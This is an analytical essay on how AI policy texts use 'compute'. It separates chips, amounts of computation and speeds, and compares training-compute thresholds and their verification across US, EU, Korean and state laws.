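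Sastry and colleagues come close to this distinction in a footnote, where they separate measuring hardware from measuring a model by its training compute. They add that rules triggered by the second measurement need not work through compute at all. Yet their list of compute governance already under way includes the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and the next administration revoked in January 2025. One of those duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another applied to owners of very large clusters, which Heim and Koessler point out is a different type of threshold because it depends on possessing machines, not on training anything. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, more clearly calls the model rules "compute-indexed" regulation.

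The next table classifies five measures under three of the definitions: Heim and colleagues' definition by purpose, the ITU's 2025 definition, and AISafety.info's.

| Measure | Which practice it is | Using compute to pursue AI policy goals | Overseeing access to and use of advanced computing resources | Controlling access to AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting AI chips | Rule on the resource | Yes | Yes | Yes |
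| Duty to report models above a training threshold | Rule on models, with computation as the measuring stick | Yes, if measuring counts as using | Yes, since thresholds are among the examples | No |
| Public research cluster | Supply of the resource | Yes | Yes, since sharing is among the examples | Only if providing access counts as controlling it |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Rule on the resource | Yes, if the aim concerns AI | Yes | Yes |
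| Data-centre energy rule adopted for climate reasons | Rule on the resource | No | Arguably, since it concerns how operators use the machines | No, unless it stops them from building |

Public clusters are the easiest case to classify. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's AI Factories as examples. These programmes offer computing time to researchers and companies, who are free not to use it.

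Identity checks are a harder case, because a rule on the resource can also include a threshold for the amount of computation. Executive Order 14110 provided for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on a sufficiently large cluster. The duty fell on the company renting out the machines, but the amount of computation determined which customers it had to report. The US Department of Commerce's proposed rule of early 2024 went further. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, it would have required US providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the size of the job. This requirement would not depend on measuring computation, but it would also cover a small business abroad that only rents a web server.

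The energy rule shows why the definition should include purpose. A limit on the electricity a data centre may use per unit of work affects the same buildings as an AI rule would, and could slow the construction of clusters. It is climate policy if its aim is to cut emissions, but the same text would be compute governance if a government adopted it to slow down AI training. Sastry and colleagues also set aside controls on computing hardware that have other purposes, such as US export controls on radiation-hardened chips. A measure can have more than one purpose, and they suggest that reports of computing use could also help regulators estimate AI's environmental impact.

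### What remains of the argument after training has finished

The two parts of the central argument use "compute" in different senses. The claim that compute is important refers to the amount of computation, which researchers have found to correlate with a model's performance, while the claim that it is a feasible target refers to hardware. Speed connects the two, since nobody can carry out 10²⁶ operations within a few months without tens of thousands of fast chips. This connection is enough for a rule about machines.

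Quantifiability is the property whose meaning shifts most easily. The section on it in Sastry and colleagues' report is about hardware, and Heim and colleagues give operations per second as the example of a measurement. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites the report for the claim that training compute is easy to quantify, and Ansari explains "quantifiable" by saying that floating-point operations are a measurable proxy for AI capability. A claim about the speed of chips has become a claim about the total computation used to train a model. The new claim may well be true, but it needs its own support. An inspector who has a chip can test its speed, but the total for a training run usually comes from the developer, who calculates it from internal records using methods that Sastry and colleagues describe as not yet fully standardised.

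Suppose a law applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator is examining a model finished last year. The cluster may still be easy to find, but it is now doing other work, and the regulator can learn nothing about last year's run from its electricity use today. The model itself is a file. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four properties, but a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability.

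The regulator also cannot withhold chips from a training run that is already over. It can fine the developer or forbid it to offer the model, and it could refuse the developer chips for the next run, in line with Belfield's proposal to make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. None of these measures retrieves copies that have already spread, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original did. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, another scarce physical input that governments track, but they accept that the comparison fails here. Nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to a developer publishing a finished model, which lets other people skip the expensive training step.

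The concentrated supply chain also matters less, because the number of chip manufacturers does not affect who holds a file. It helps only indirectly, since a handful of cloud companies probably have records of the run. Quantifiability is weakened least, because the number of operations the run used is fixed, though someone still has to establish it.

The argument for compute governance is stronger for rules that apply earlier. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to report training that was planned or under way, when somebody could still inspect the cluster or turn it off.

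Heim and Koessler defend rules for finished models in another way, relying little on the properties of hardware. They argue that training compute roughly tracks a model's capabilities and risks, is easy to calculate, and is known before deployment. Because developers plan large runs carefully, they can estimate it even before training starts. Training compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold avoids burdening smaller companies. Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter, followed by closer tests. They also list the advantage that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the figure, which does depend on hardware.

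### Checking a reported run against hardware records

Sastry and colleagues would probably reply this way. The footnote that separates the two kinds of measurement adds that regulators can use hardware to check whether developers are respecting a threshold. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, which provides the data for a simple check.

*Governing Through the Cloud* calls the method "compute accounting". In its simplest form, it applies the chip-time calculation used for EngGPT2 to a customer's rented chips. Assuming the chips ran at peak speed gives the most computation the customer could have done. An H100 at full 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a customer who has rented fewer than 28 million H100-hours cannot have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. For 8-bit arithmetic, the limit is 14 million H100-hours. Below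 these limits, billing records alone can confirm a developer's statement that it stayed under the 10²⁶ threshold.

The records are less useful above those levels. The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier example took 69 million chip-hours, in which the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer reported 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, the bills could not show that this was false, because it would be correct if the chips had averaged 36 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40.

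Even specialists can misestimate how many chips a training run needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent of peak, to reach 10²⁶ operations. But those figures give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. A regulator who looked only at customers with 60,000 or more chips would miss a run on 40,000 that crossed the threshold.

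Providers could narrow the range by measuring how many operations the chips perform, using counters in the chips or their electricity use. This still gives only an upper limit, because some of the operations may belong to trial runs or to answering users' questions. To separate these uses, a provider would have to classify its customers' work. Researchers have trained software that identifies AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, but mostly on jobs they had run themselves, and one error in twenty may be too many if each false alarm goes to a regulator. The law also has to say which work counts as training, since regulators often leave newer training methods uncounted, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

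A developer who wants to avoid the threshold can split a model's training between two cloud companies so that neither sees the total amount of compute. The paper proposes also monitoring the rate of computation and flagging any customer whose rented hardware is fast enough to reach the threshold. That would catch some evasion, but fast hardware shows only that a customer could reach the threshold. The paper would apply the same duties to developers that own their clusters, but then the company reporting a training run would also keep the records meant to verify its report.

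The reply is therefore sound in principle, but the rules that Ansari reviewed in 2026 included hardly any such checks. The American and European thresholds relied on developers' self-reported figures, and Ansari found no independent technical mechanism for verifying them in the United States, the EU or the United Kingdom. ITU had also described methods for verifying large training runs as nascent. Chips that securely count their own operations would help most. The H100 already has counters that could do part of this, but its designers intended them for debugging and did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

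### Conceded risks and the exemption for small-scale computing

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance can do harm as well as good. Monitoring what people compute can expose private information and trade secrets, and a government file on every large training run would be an obvious target for spies. Control over chips also concentrates power. Officials could use that control to suppress dissent, large companies could try to bend the rules in their favor, and an attacker who took over a remote off switch could disable important infrastructure.

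Evasion takes different forms depending on the rule. Buyers have responded to US export controls by smuggling chips, using chips that the controls don't cover, and renting access through the cloud. In the longer term, the controls give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American parts, which would reduce the concentration that made the controls possible. Someone may be able to evade a rule that uses compute as a measuring stick just by filing an inaccurate report. Public clusters give people little reason to evade anything, but a government that pays for researchers' time on commercial clouds instead of building its own machines can strengthen the largest cloud companies.

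Some dangerous models may also need little computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. A threshold low enough to cover harmful models of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

To limit the damage, Sastry and colleagues first recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a well-targeted rule would affect very few people. They also recommend privacy-preserving technology, regular reviews and legal safeguards such as judicial review, and would reserve controls on compute for harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate.

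A drafter who follows this advice has to decide what counts as small. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example is small if measured by speed, but not if measured by the total number of operations it eventually performs. Cost is not a stable measure either. Sastry and colleagues say that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million to rent, more than any individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford. Heim and Koessler, assuming a lower hourly rate, put the cost at $70 million in the same year, and they cite evidence that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

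"Non-AI" is harder to define, because it can describe either a machine or the work it does. Sastry and colleagues define AI chips by their intended market, as high-end data-centre chips "targeted at AI use cases". This definition excludes gaming chips, although they accept that someone might one day train a model on many of them linked together. It includes the AI chips that a weather service buys for climate simulations. If the exemption covers non-AI work instead, the weather service is exempt, but a regulator can confirm that the work is non-AI only by monitoring what the chips run, which is one of the privacy risks the exemption is meant to reduce.

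## Why are the terms confused with one another?

The phrase "non-AI compute" is hard to apply to a weather service's AI chips because "compute" can mean either the machine or the work it does. Specialists rarely find this confusing because they know which one they mean, but their readers often have only the word to go on. Heim and colleagues open the summary of their article with "Computing power – compute for short" and then use "compute" for at least three things. The compute that trained a model is a number of operations. The "reserve of compute" that a government might buy consists of chips. To show that compute is easy to measure, they give the example of how many operations a chip can perform per second, which is a speed.

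A statement about compute can be clear in context and still mislead someone who applies it to another sense of the word. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how outsiders could check what AI developers do, repeats the argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. All three points are about hardware, and the first measurement the brief suggests is operations per second. An inspector who relied on that measurement to check a limit on training runs would know how fast the cluster is but not how long it ran.

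ITU notes that people often use "compute" and "computing power" interchangeably, and it defines both as the resources that software needs to run. In the next paragraph, it discusses the "total amount of compute used for inference", which is closer to a count of operations.

### An abbreviation that looks like a rate

Someone who sees "FLOPs" in a legal text and looks it up may well find FLOPS, the unit of speed, and mistakenly add "per second" to a total count of operations.

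The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft of the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, based its threshold on the "cumulative amount of compute" measured in "floating point operations (FLOPs)". The adopted wording, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, uses "computation" instead and drops the abbreviation, but commentators continued to use "compute" and "FLOPs".

In *European Commission Issues Guidelines For Providers Of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a client note republished on the legal site Mondaq, the law firm WilmerHale writes that the guidelines define training compute as the cumulative number of "floating point operations per second (FLOPs)" used to train a model. Operations per second is a rate, which cannot accumulate, and the firm clearly meant the total, because it adds "computing operations" immediately after. Taken literally, though, its wording would mean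 that a model is presumed to be general-purpose only if the developer trained it at more than 10²³ operations per second. That would take about 100 million H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, so no existing model would qualify.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, expands the abbreviation in the same way when it describes the thresholds in US state bills. SecurityWeek, a cybersecurity news site, spelled out the American threshold of 10²⁶ as 100 septillion "calculations each second". A machine that fast would need around 100 billion H100 chips.

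Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, describes a total amount of computation in words that suggest a speed. Its *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models* explains that multiplying 42 by 42 and adding 17.32 takes two floating-point operations (FLOP). A few lines later, it reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model "achieves" 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPS "in the training performance used". That number is the total for the training run. Reaching it as a speed would take about 19 billion data-centre GPUs, based on RTR's own figure for one GPU. "Performance" may be a translation of the German *Leistung*, which can mean an achievement, an output or, in physics, power.

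Usage varies even within one law firm. Pinsent Masons uses "FLOPS" for the AI Act's total in one article and "FLOP" in another, each time calling it a measure of computing power.

These errors probably survive because they seldom affect the author's conclusion. CSIS finds that the EU's thresholds are lower than the American ones, which is correct whether the unit is operations or operations per second, as long as it is the same for both. The difference is hard to miss when someone has to calculate. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converts the two thresholds into dollars, which requires both a total and a speed, so the post uses "FLOPs" for the total and "Flops per chip second" for the speed.

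These examples do not show how common the mistake is. Some publications avoid it, including the European Commission's set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which uses "floating-point operations (FLOP)".

### From chips to risk in one word

Policy arguments about compute usually depend on five steps. A developer has chips, the chips give it computing capacity, it uses some of that capacity to train a model, the training makes the model capable, and a capable model may be dangerous. "Compute" can mean the chips, the capacity or the use of that capacity in training, and people arguing hastily can use the word to cover all five steps.

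Each step from computing capacity to training runs, capability and harm is only an approximation. ITU says that most available AI computing resources go to running models rather than training them, so a company with a very large capacity has not necessarily done a very large training run. Heim and colleagues point out that developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of capability, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations should produce a better model each year. Whether a capable model does any harm depends partly on who uses it and what safeguards it has.

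EU lawmakers distinguished computation from capability and risk. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls the amount of computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and crossing the threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk rather than a finding of it. RTR's shorter explanation is that the Act uses the number of operations as a substitute for "the power of a model". "Power" here means capability, a third sense that readers must distinguish from computing power and electrical power.

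*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) is about neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells and compute in brief pulses. It says that "compute accounting" has become the dominant proxy for capability and risk, but *Governing Through the Cloud* used that phrase differently, for a way of estimating a customer's computation from the chips the customer rents. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* also says that the practice presumes a link between capability and "computational throughput". Throughput is a rate, but the EU and US training thresholds the paper cites are totals.

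They also write that US export controls "use FLOP thresholds" to restrict advanced chips, and that these limits are similar to the ones for training. But the controls are based mainly on a chip's speed, weighted by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A new chip has no total number of operations to compare with a limit, because nobody has run it yet. If the limit were an amount of computation, whether a chip reached it would depend on how long the buyer ran it. A single H100 at full 16-bit speed would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a limit of that size would not block any chip. Heim and colleagues avoid the problem by treating training thresholds and export controls on listed technologies as different kinds of rule.

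The mistake barely affects the paper's main argument. A spiking chip performs few floating-point operations, so it would score low whether a regulator counted total operations or operations per second. But the two kinds of rule would need different changes. A training threshold would need a new measure of the work that went into a model, while an export control would need a new way to rate a chip before anyone uses it.

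### "Compute" as the name of a policy

Writers sometimes use "compute" to mean compute governance rather than the resource. Heim and colleagues, for example, write that "compute may be an inappropriate tool" for governing specialised models that are dangerous but need little computation. The rest of their paragraph makes this meaning clear. The chips themselves work well for building such models, which is why the models are a concern.

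ITU makes the opposite substitution when it calls compute governance an area where measurements can be "more straightforward and quantifiable". People can measure the resource, but the success of a policy for controlling it is about as hard to measure as that of any other policy. On the same page, ITU puts the lack of good methods for enforcing reporting rules under the heading "Compute". A reader skimming the headings could easily think that machines were in short supply.

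Confusing compute with controls on compute is a separate mistake from confusing amounts with speeds, and it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Better algorithms let a developer do more with each operation, which makes compute more effective but makes restricting it less effective, because a rival can manage with fewer chips. A minister who hears that "compute is becoming less effective" might cancel an order for a public cluster, when the adviser was talking about export controls. The adviser could have prevented the misunderstanding by saying "compute controls".

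### Does the jargon do any harm?

In conversation, people usually don't need to distinguish computing power from an amount of computation. An engineer who asks for more compute will be happy with either extra chips or extra hours on the existing ones. "Compute" is also quicker to say than "amount of computation". In writing, context often makes the meaning clear. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for companies, mentions "training compute exceeding 10²⁶ FLOPs" without defining either term, but few readers who know the subject will think it refers to a speed.

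MediaPost's *'Compute' Is A Jargonistic Scourge That Media Should Ban* (2026) accepts that some shorthand is useful and that software engineers need separate words for hardware, memory and processing. It argues that good technical language gives up familiarity for precision, but that "compute" is less familiar without being more precise. In the columnist's view, the word "sounds scientific without requiring specificity" and shows that the speaker belongs to the industry.

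It is fair to expect precision, and a boast about having "more compute" is imprecise. The column's other objections are less convincing. It objects to using a verb as a noun and compares this to saying that hungry people lack "eat", but "compute" was an English noun centuries before cloud computing. The column also gives no evidence that people use the word to sound like insiders. The word would probably have spread anyway, because it is a short name for one of the industry's largest costs.

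A ban would not have prevented most of the errors described here either. WilmerHale, CSIS and SecurityWeek all wrongly added a unit of time, and SecurityWeek did so in a story that uses "computing power", one of the columnist's preferred replacements.

### One Korean threshold in several translations

Context is a less reliable guide to meaning once a text has been translated. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on the largest AI systems, and its enforcement decree sets the threshold. A summary by the legal publisher Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, gives the draft threshold as an amount of computation. An English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives it as a rate in the main text and an amount in the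 annex.

Other accounts in English include *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), written for the Stimson Center, a think tank; *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals; and a report in Asia Business Daily. The CCIA, an American technology trade association, had its comments on the decree translated from English into Korean (CCIA, 2025).

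| Source | How it describes the threshold of 10²⁶ | What the words literally mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers | "cumulative computation", in floating-point operations | An amount |
| Ministry of Science and ICT, annex | "cumulative computational operations" | An amount |
| Ministry of Science and ICT, main text | "cumulative computational power", in operations per second | A rate that somehow accumulates |
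| Lee | "computational capability", in operations per second | A rate |
| IAPP | Floating-point operations per second | A rate |
| Asia Business Daily | "cumulative computational workload", in FLOPS | An amount, in a unit normally used for a rate |
| CCIA, in Korean | 누적 연산 용량, "cumulative computing capacity" | A capacity that somehow accumulates |

The "per second" in the ministry's English press release may be a translator's mistake, since the release also gets the law's starting date wrong. Lee's version is not a typing error, because a footnote explains that FLOPs measure the calculations a computer performs in one second. A rule based on calculations per second would apply to fast machines, since a finished model has no speed until somebody runs it on one. Lee also writes that the standard for "high-performance" AI is still unclear. That may be right, because the decree leaves some of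 the criteria to the minister, but the number of operations is the clearest part of the standard.

No one would have noticed the mistake from the outcome. Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad yet met the standard. That would also have been true if the threshold had been a speed, and would have remained true for a very long time. Officials have recognised the general problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, which called terminology "a necessary basis for technical standards".

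### When a legal text gives no other clue

In conversation, a listener can ask what "compute" meant, but the reader of a statute has only the text, and a company facing a fine has good reason to look for the reading that suits it. Sometimes the unit clarifies an imprecise term. *The FRONTIER Act*, a US bill of July 2026, refers to a "quantity of computing power" but then gives a number of operations. An absurd result can also reveal a mistake, because a court would probably hesitate to read a safety rule as covering nobody.

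The confusion is harder to notice when a threshold is a ratio, because a ratio has no unit and the wrong reading doesn't produce an impossibly large number. According to WilmerHale, a company that modifies somebody else's model may take on a provider's duties under the Commission's guidelines if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose the original was trained on 30,000 chips for 90 days, and a company fine-tunes it for six hours on 12,000 chips of the same kind, running equally efficiently. The company has used about 0.1 per cent of the original amount of computation, but it would exceed the threshold under WilmerHale's "per second" definition because its cluster is 40 per cent as fast. Another company could retrain the model for a year on 3,000 of the same chips, use about 41 per cent of the original amount, and stay below the threshold because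 its cluster is only 10 per cent as fast.

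## How do US laws on AI models define computing power?

Executive Order 14110 uses "computing power" for two different quantities on a single page of the Federal Register (2023). The order, revoked in January 2025, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on large models and large clusters. Computing power means an amount of computation when the order applies the term to models, but it has to mean speed when applied to clusters, because a cluster can keep calculating for as long as it is maintained and so has no fixed number of operations "available".

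The order defines more than thirty terms, but neither "computing power" nor "compute" is among them. Readers have to rely on the units.

| Wording in the order | What it measures | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations | Amount of computation | Models whose developers had to report |
| "the amount of total computing power available in each cluster" | Processing speed, though the order gives no unit here | A figure that owners of large clusters had to report |
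| "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second | Peak processing speed | Clusters whose owners had to report |
| "theoretical maximum compute capacity", with the same number | Peak processing speed | Clusters on which a foreign cloud customer's training could be reportable |

Both numerical tests count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid them by calculating with whole numbers. The order's definition of an operation includes any "mathematical operation or assignment", and an assignment only stores a value. The order was probably not meant to count work that the usual methods leave out, but read literally it does, so a developer following it would report a higher total than Our World in Data would for the same model.

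The cluster test had two further conditions. The machines had to be in one data centre, so a company with 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in each of two data centres had no cluster to report, although its combined speed was over the limit. The machines also had to be "transitively connected" by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. This excluded a warehouse of unconnected servers, but two machines could be connected through a chain of fast links instead of directly. The order did not specify a number format either, so the limit could mean anything from about 25,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. A company with no cluster to report could still have to report its model, like the developer in the earlier example who trains for 289 days on 10,000 H100s.

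The order did not define "trained" in its threshold for models. It did not specify whether fine-tuning or other later training counted towards the 10²⁶ operations, and it had no rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The threshold had no price test and applied to "any model", whatever it did. It was a stopgap until the Secretary set better conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

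### SB 1047 added a price

California's legislature adopted the order's wording in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's database of AI laws, also refers to a "quantity of computing power" greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The bill clarified the cluster test by requiring "at least" 10²⁰ operations per second, where the order gave only the number. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so machines in two buildings joined by a fast enough network would have counted as one cluster.

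The larger change was a second condition for models. The computing power also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company that owned its chips would have used the same market prices, so it could not have avoided the law by training a model at lower cost on its own machines.

At Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the 29-day run that reaches 10²⁶ operations costs between $104 million and $208 million, so the price condition would have made no difference to that run. But if the developer used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers and the chips ran at the same share of their peak, the run would need half as many chip-hours for the same number of operations. At $2 an hour it would then cost about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered the model.

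Falling prices would have had a similar effect. If the price of computation keeps halving about every two years, a run that costs $140 million today would cost less than $100 million in about a year, but the bill would have raised its dollar threshold with inflation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations but not the one for cost, so the law's coverage would have depended increasingly on cost.

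SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier version that had the same number of operations but no minimum cost. Adding the minimum probably changed little at first, since 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic.

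The fine-tuning test applied only to models that were already covered. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of "a trained covered model or covered model derivative", and it had no rule for adding the computing power a developer used in later training to the original total. A model that started just below the threshold could therefore have been trained much further without clearly coming under the law.

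The bill also left a gap for cheap fine-tuning. It regulated "derivatives" of covered models, including copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the $10 million condition applied to these copies too. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless it qualified in another way, such as by being combined with other software. This looks like a drafting mistake, because most fine-tuning costs far less than $10 million.

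The bill did not mention distillation. Distillation adjusts the new model's weights without changing the old model's, so it was not fine-tuning as the bill defined it. A distilled model would have been covered only if its own training met the main test.

### SB 53 counts later training

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, whose report led to SB 53. The California State Assembly analysis calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 mostly imposes transparency duties and has been in force since January 2026.

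SB 53 keeps the phrase "quantity of computing power" and the number 10²⁶, but it removes the price and makes clear that later training counts. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. The reference to the original run suggests that trial runs don't count, though the law does not explicitly exclude them.

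SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of model than the executive order did. A frontier model must be a foundation model, which the law defines as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The order's "any model" would have included a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but SB 53 probably would not.

Revenue now determines how much a developer has to do. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue is easier for an outsider to check than the price of a training run, especially if the company publishes accounts. It also has nothing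 to do with computing, so a retailer with that much revenue would be a large frontier developer as soon as it trained one very large model.

The counting rule works well when one company does all the training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so it appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has used that much. On this reading, nobody has the duties of a frontier developer for that model under California's law.

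The second company's lawyers would favor that reading, but the state could argue that the threshold includes the original run, no matter who carried it out. The state's reading is awkward too, because anyone who downloaded a model above the threshold and fine-tuned it for an afternoon, including a university student, could become a frontier developer. I would expect a court to look for a reading between the two, but the text offers no obvious one.

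SB 53 does not mention distillation, such as using a frontier model to write training material for a smaller model. The smaller model will stay outside the law if its own training takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It is less clear whether the operations used to write the material count toward the smaller model's total.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It can't change them itself, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency set a new number of operations by regulation. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definitions, as far as that suits the purpose of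 SB 53.

Counting later training makes the first of these aims harder to achieve. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can plan its original training run in detail. But the developer may not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until it sees how the base model performs.

### New York removed its tests for price and distillation

New York rewrote the definitions in its RAISE Act before they took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The bill containing those changes, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published in January, replaced the whole article of the law. The governor signed that bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The act applies from 1 January 2027, a date that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still showed in November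 2026.

The first version of the bill, an early print from the New York State Senate, does not use the phrase "computing power". It refers to more than 10²⁶ "computational operations", which is clearly an amount. It also defines "compute cost", a term that is not in the other laws, as the cost of the compute used in training at average published cloud prices in the United States. The definition does not explain what "compute" includes. If "compute" includes storage, as it does in some dictionaries, the cost of the same training run is a little higher.

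Under the version that Hochul signed, a frontier model had to pass both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost of $100 million. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost was more than $5 million.

For that money, a developer could buy about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. This is less than a twenty-fifth of the main threshold. The act could therefore cover a distilled model that would have been far too small to be covered if trained in the ordinary way. The early print limited distillation to training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a regulator would have had to compare the two models' abilities as well as check the cost.

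Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the amended act drops the $100 million condition and the distillation route and adopts California's revenue test for large developers. The new definition of a frontier model matches SB 53's almost word for word. It includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it brings back "quantity of computing power" in place of "computational operations". Matching California's text probably helps companies that operate in both states, but "computational operations" was the clearer phrase.

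AI Law Wiki describes this as a shift from a compute-based threshold to a revenue-based one. That is true of the test for large developers, which the first version required to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but the definition of a frontier model still depends on computation. A start-up that has spent $150 million on training and earned nothing would have been a large developer under the first version, but is a frontier developer with fewer duties under the amended one.

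The next table compares how these texts treat the cases that usually cause trouble.

| Text | Does later training count towards 10²⁶? | Price of the computation | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Not specified | None | Not mentioned |
| SB 1047 | Not specified, with a separate test for fine-tuning a covered model | More than $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Not mentioned |
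| SB 53 | Yes | None | Not mentioned |
| RAISE, as signed in December 2025 | The definition refers only to a model "trained using" the operations | More than $100 million | Covered above $5 million |
| RAISE, as amended in March 2026 | Yes | None | Not mentioned |

### The Treasury's thresholds for investment in China

The Treasury's outbound-investment rule, in effect since January 2025, uses the same kind of measure for another purpose. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies, including AI, and places its duties on the investor rather than the developer.

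An investor must notify the Treasury if the Chinese company is developing an AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations, and may not invest if the figure is above 10²⁵. The ban starts at 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. Some intended uses, such as military ones, can bring a system under the rule whatever its training compute. All three thresholds are amounts of computation, and the rule has no price test.

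The thresholds are lower than the one for domestic models, by a factor of ten for the ban and a thousand for notification. This reflects the rule's purpose, which is to determine whether American money should help a Chinese company build a model, even if that model is not among the most capable in the world. An investor also has a harder job than a developer, who can look up its own records, because the investor has to find out how many operations another company has used or plans to use.

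### Federal proposals in 2026

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It uses the familiar phrase "quantity of computing power", followed by a number of operations. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, which, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, largely followed the definition of a frontier model in recent state laws but added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. California and New York use revenue only to identify large frontier developers.

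This difference matters more because the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). If Congress passed the bill with the June draft's approach to revenue, a company with a very large model and little revenue could lose its duties under state law without gaining any under federal law.

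In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the company's Advanced AI Framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The framework, published in June, would cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

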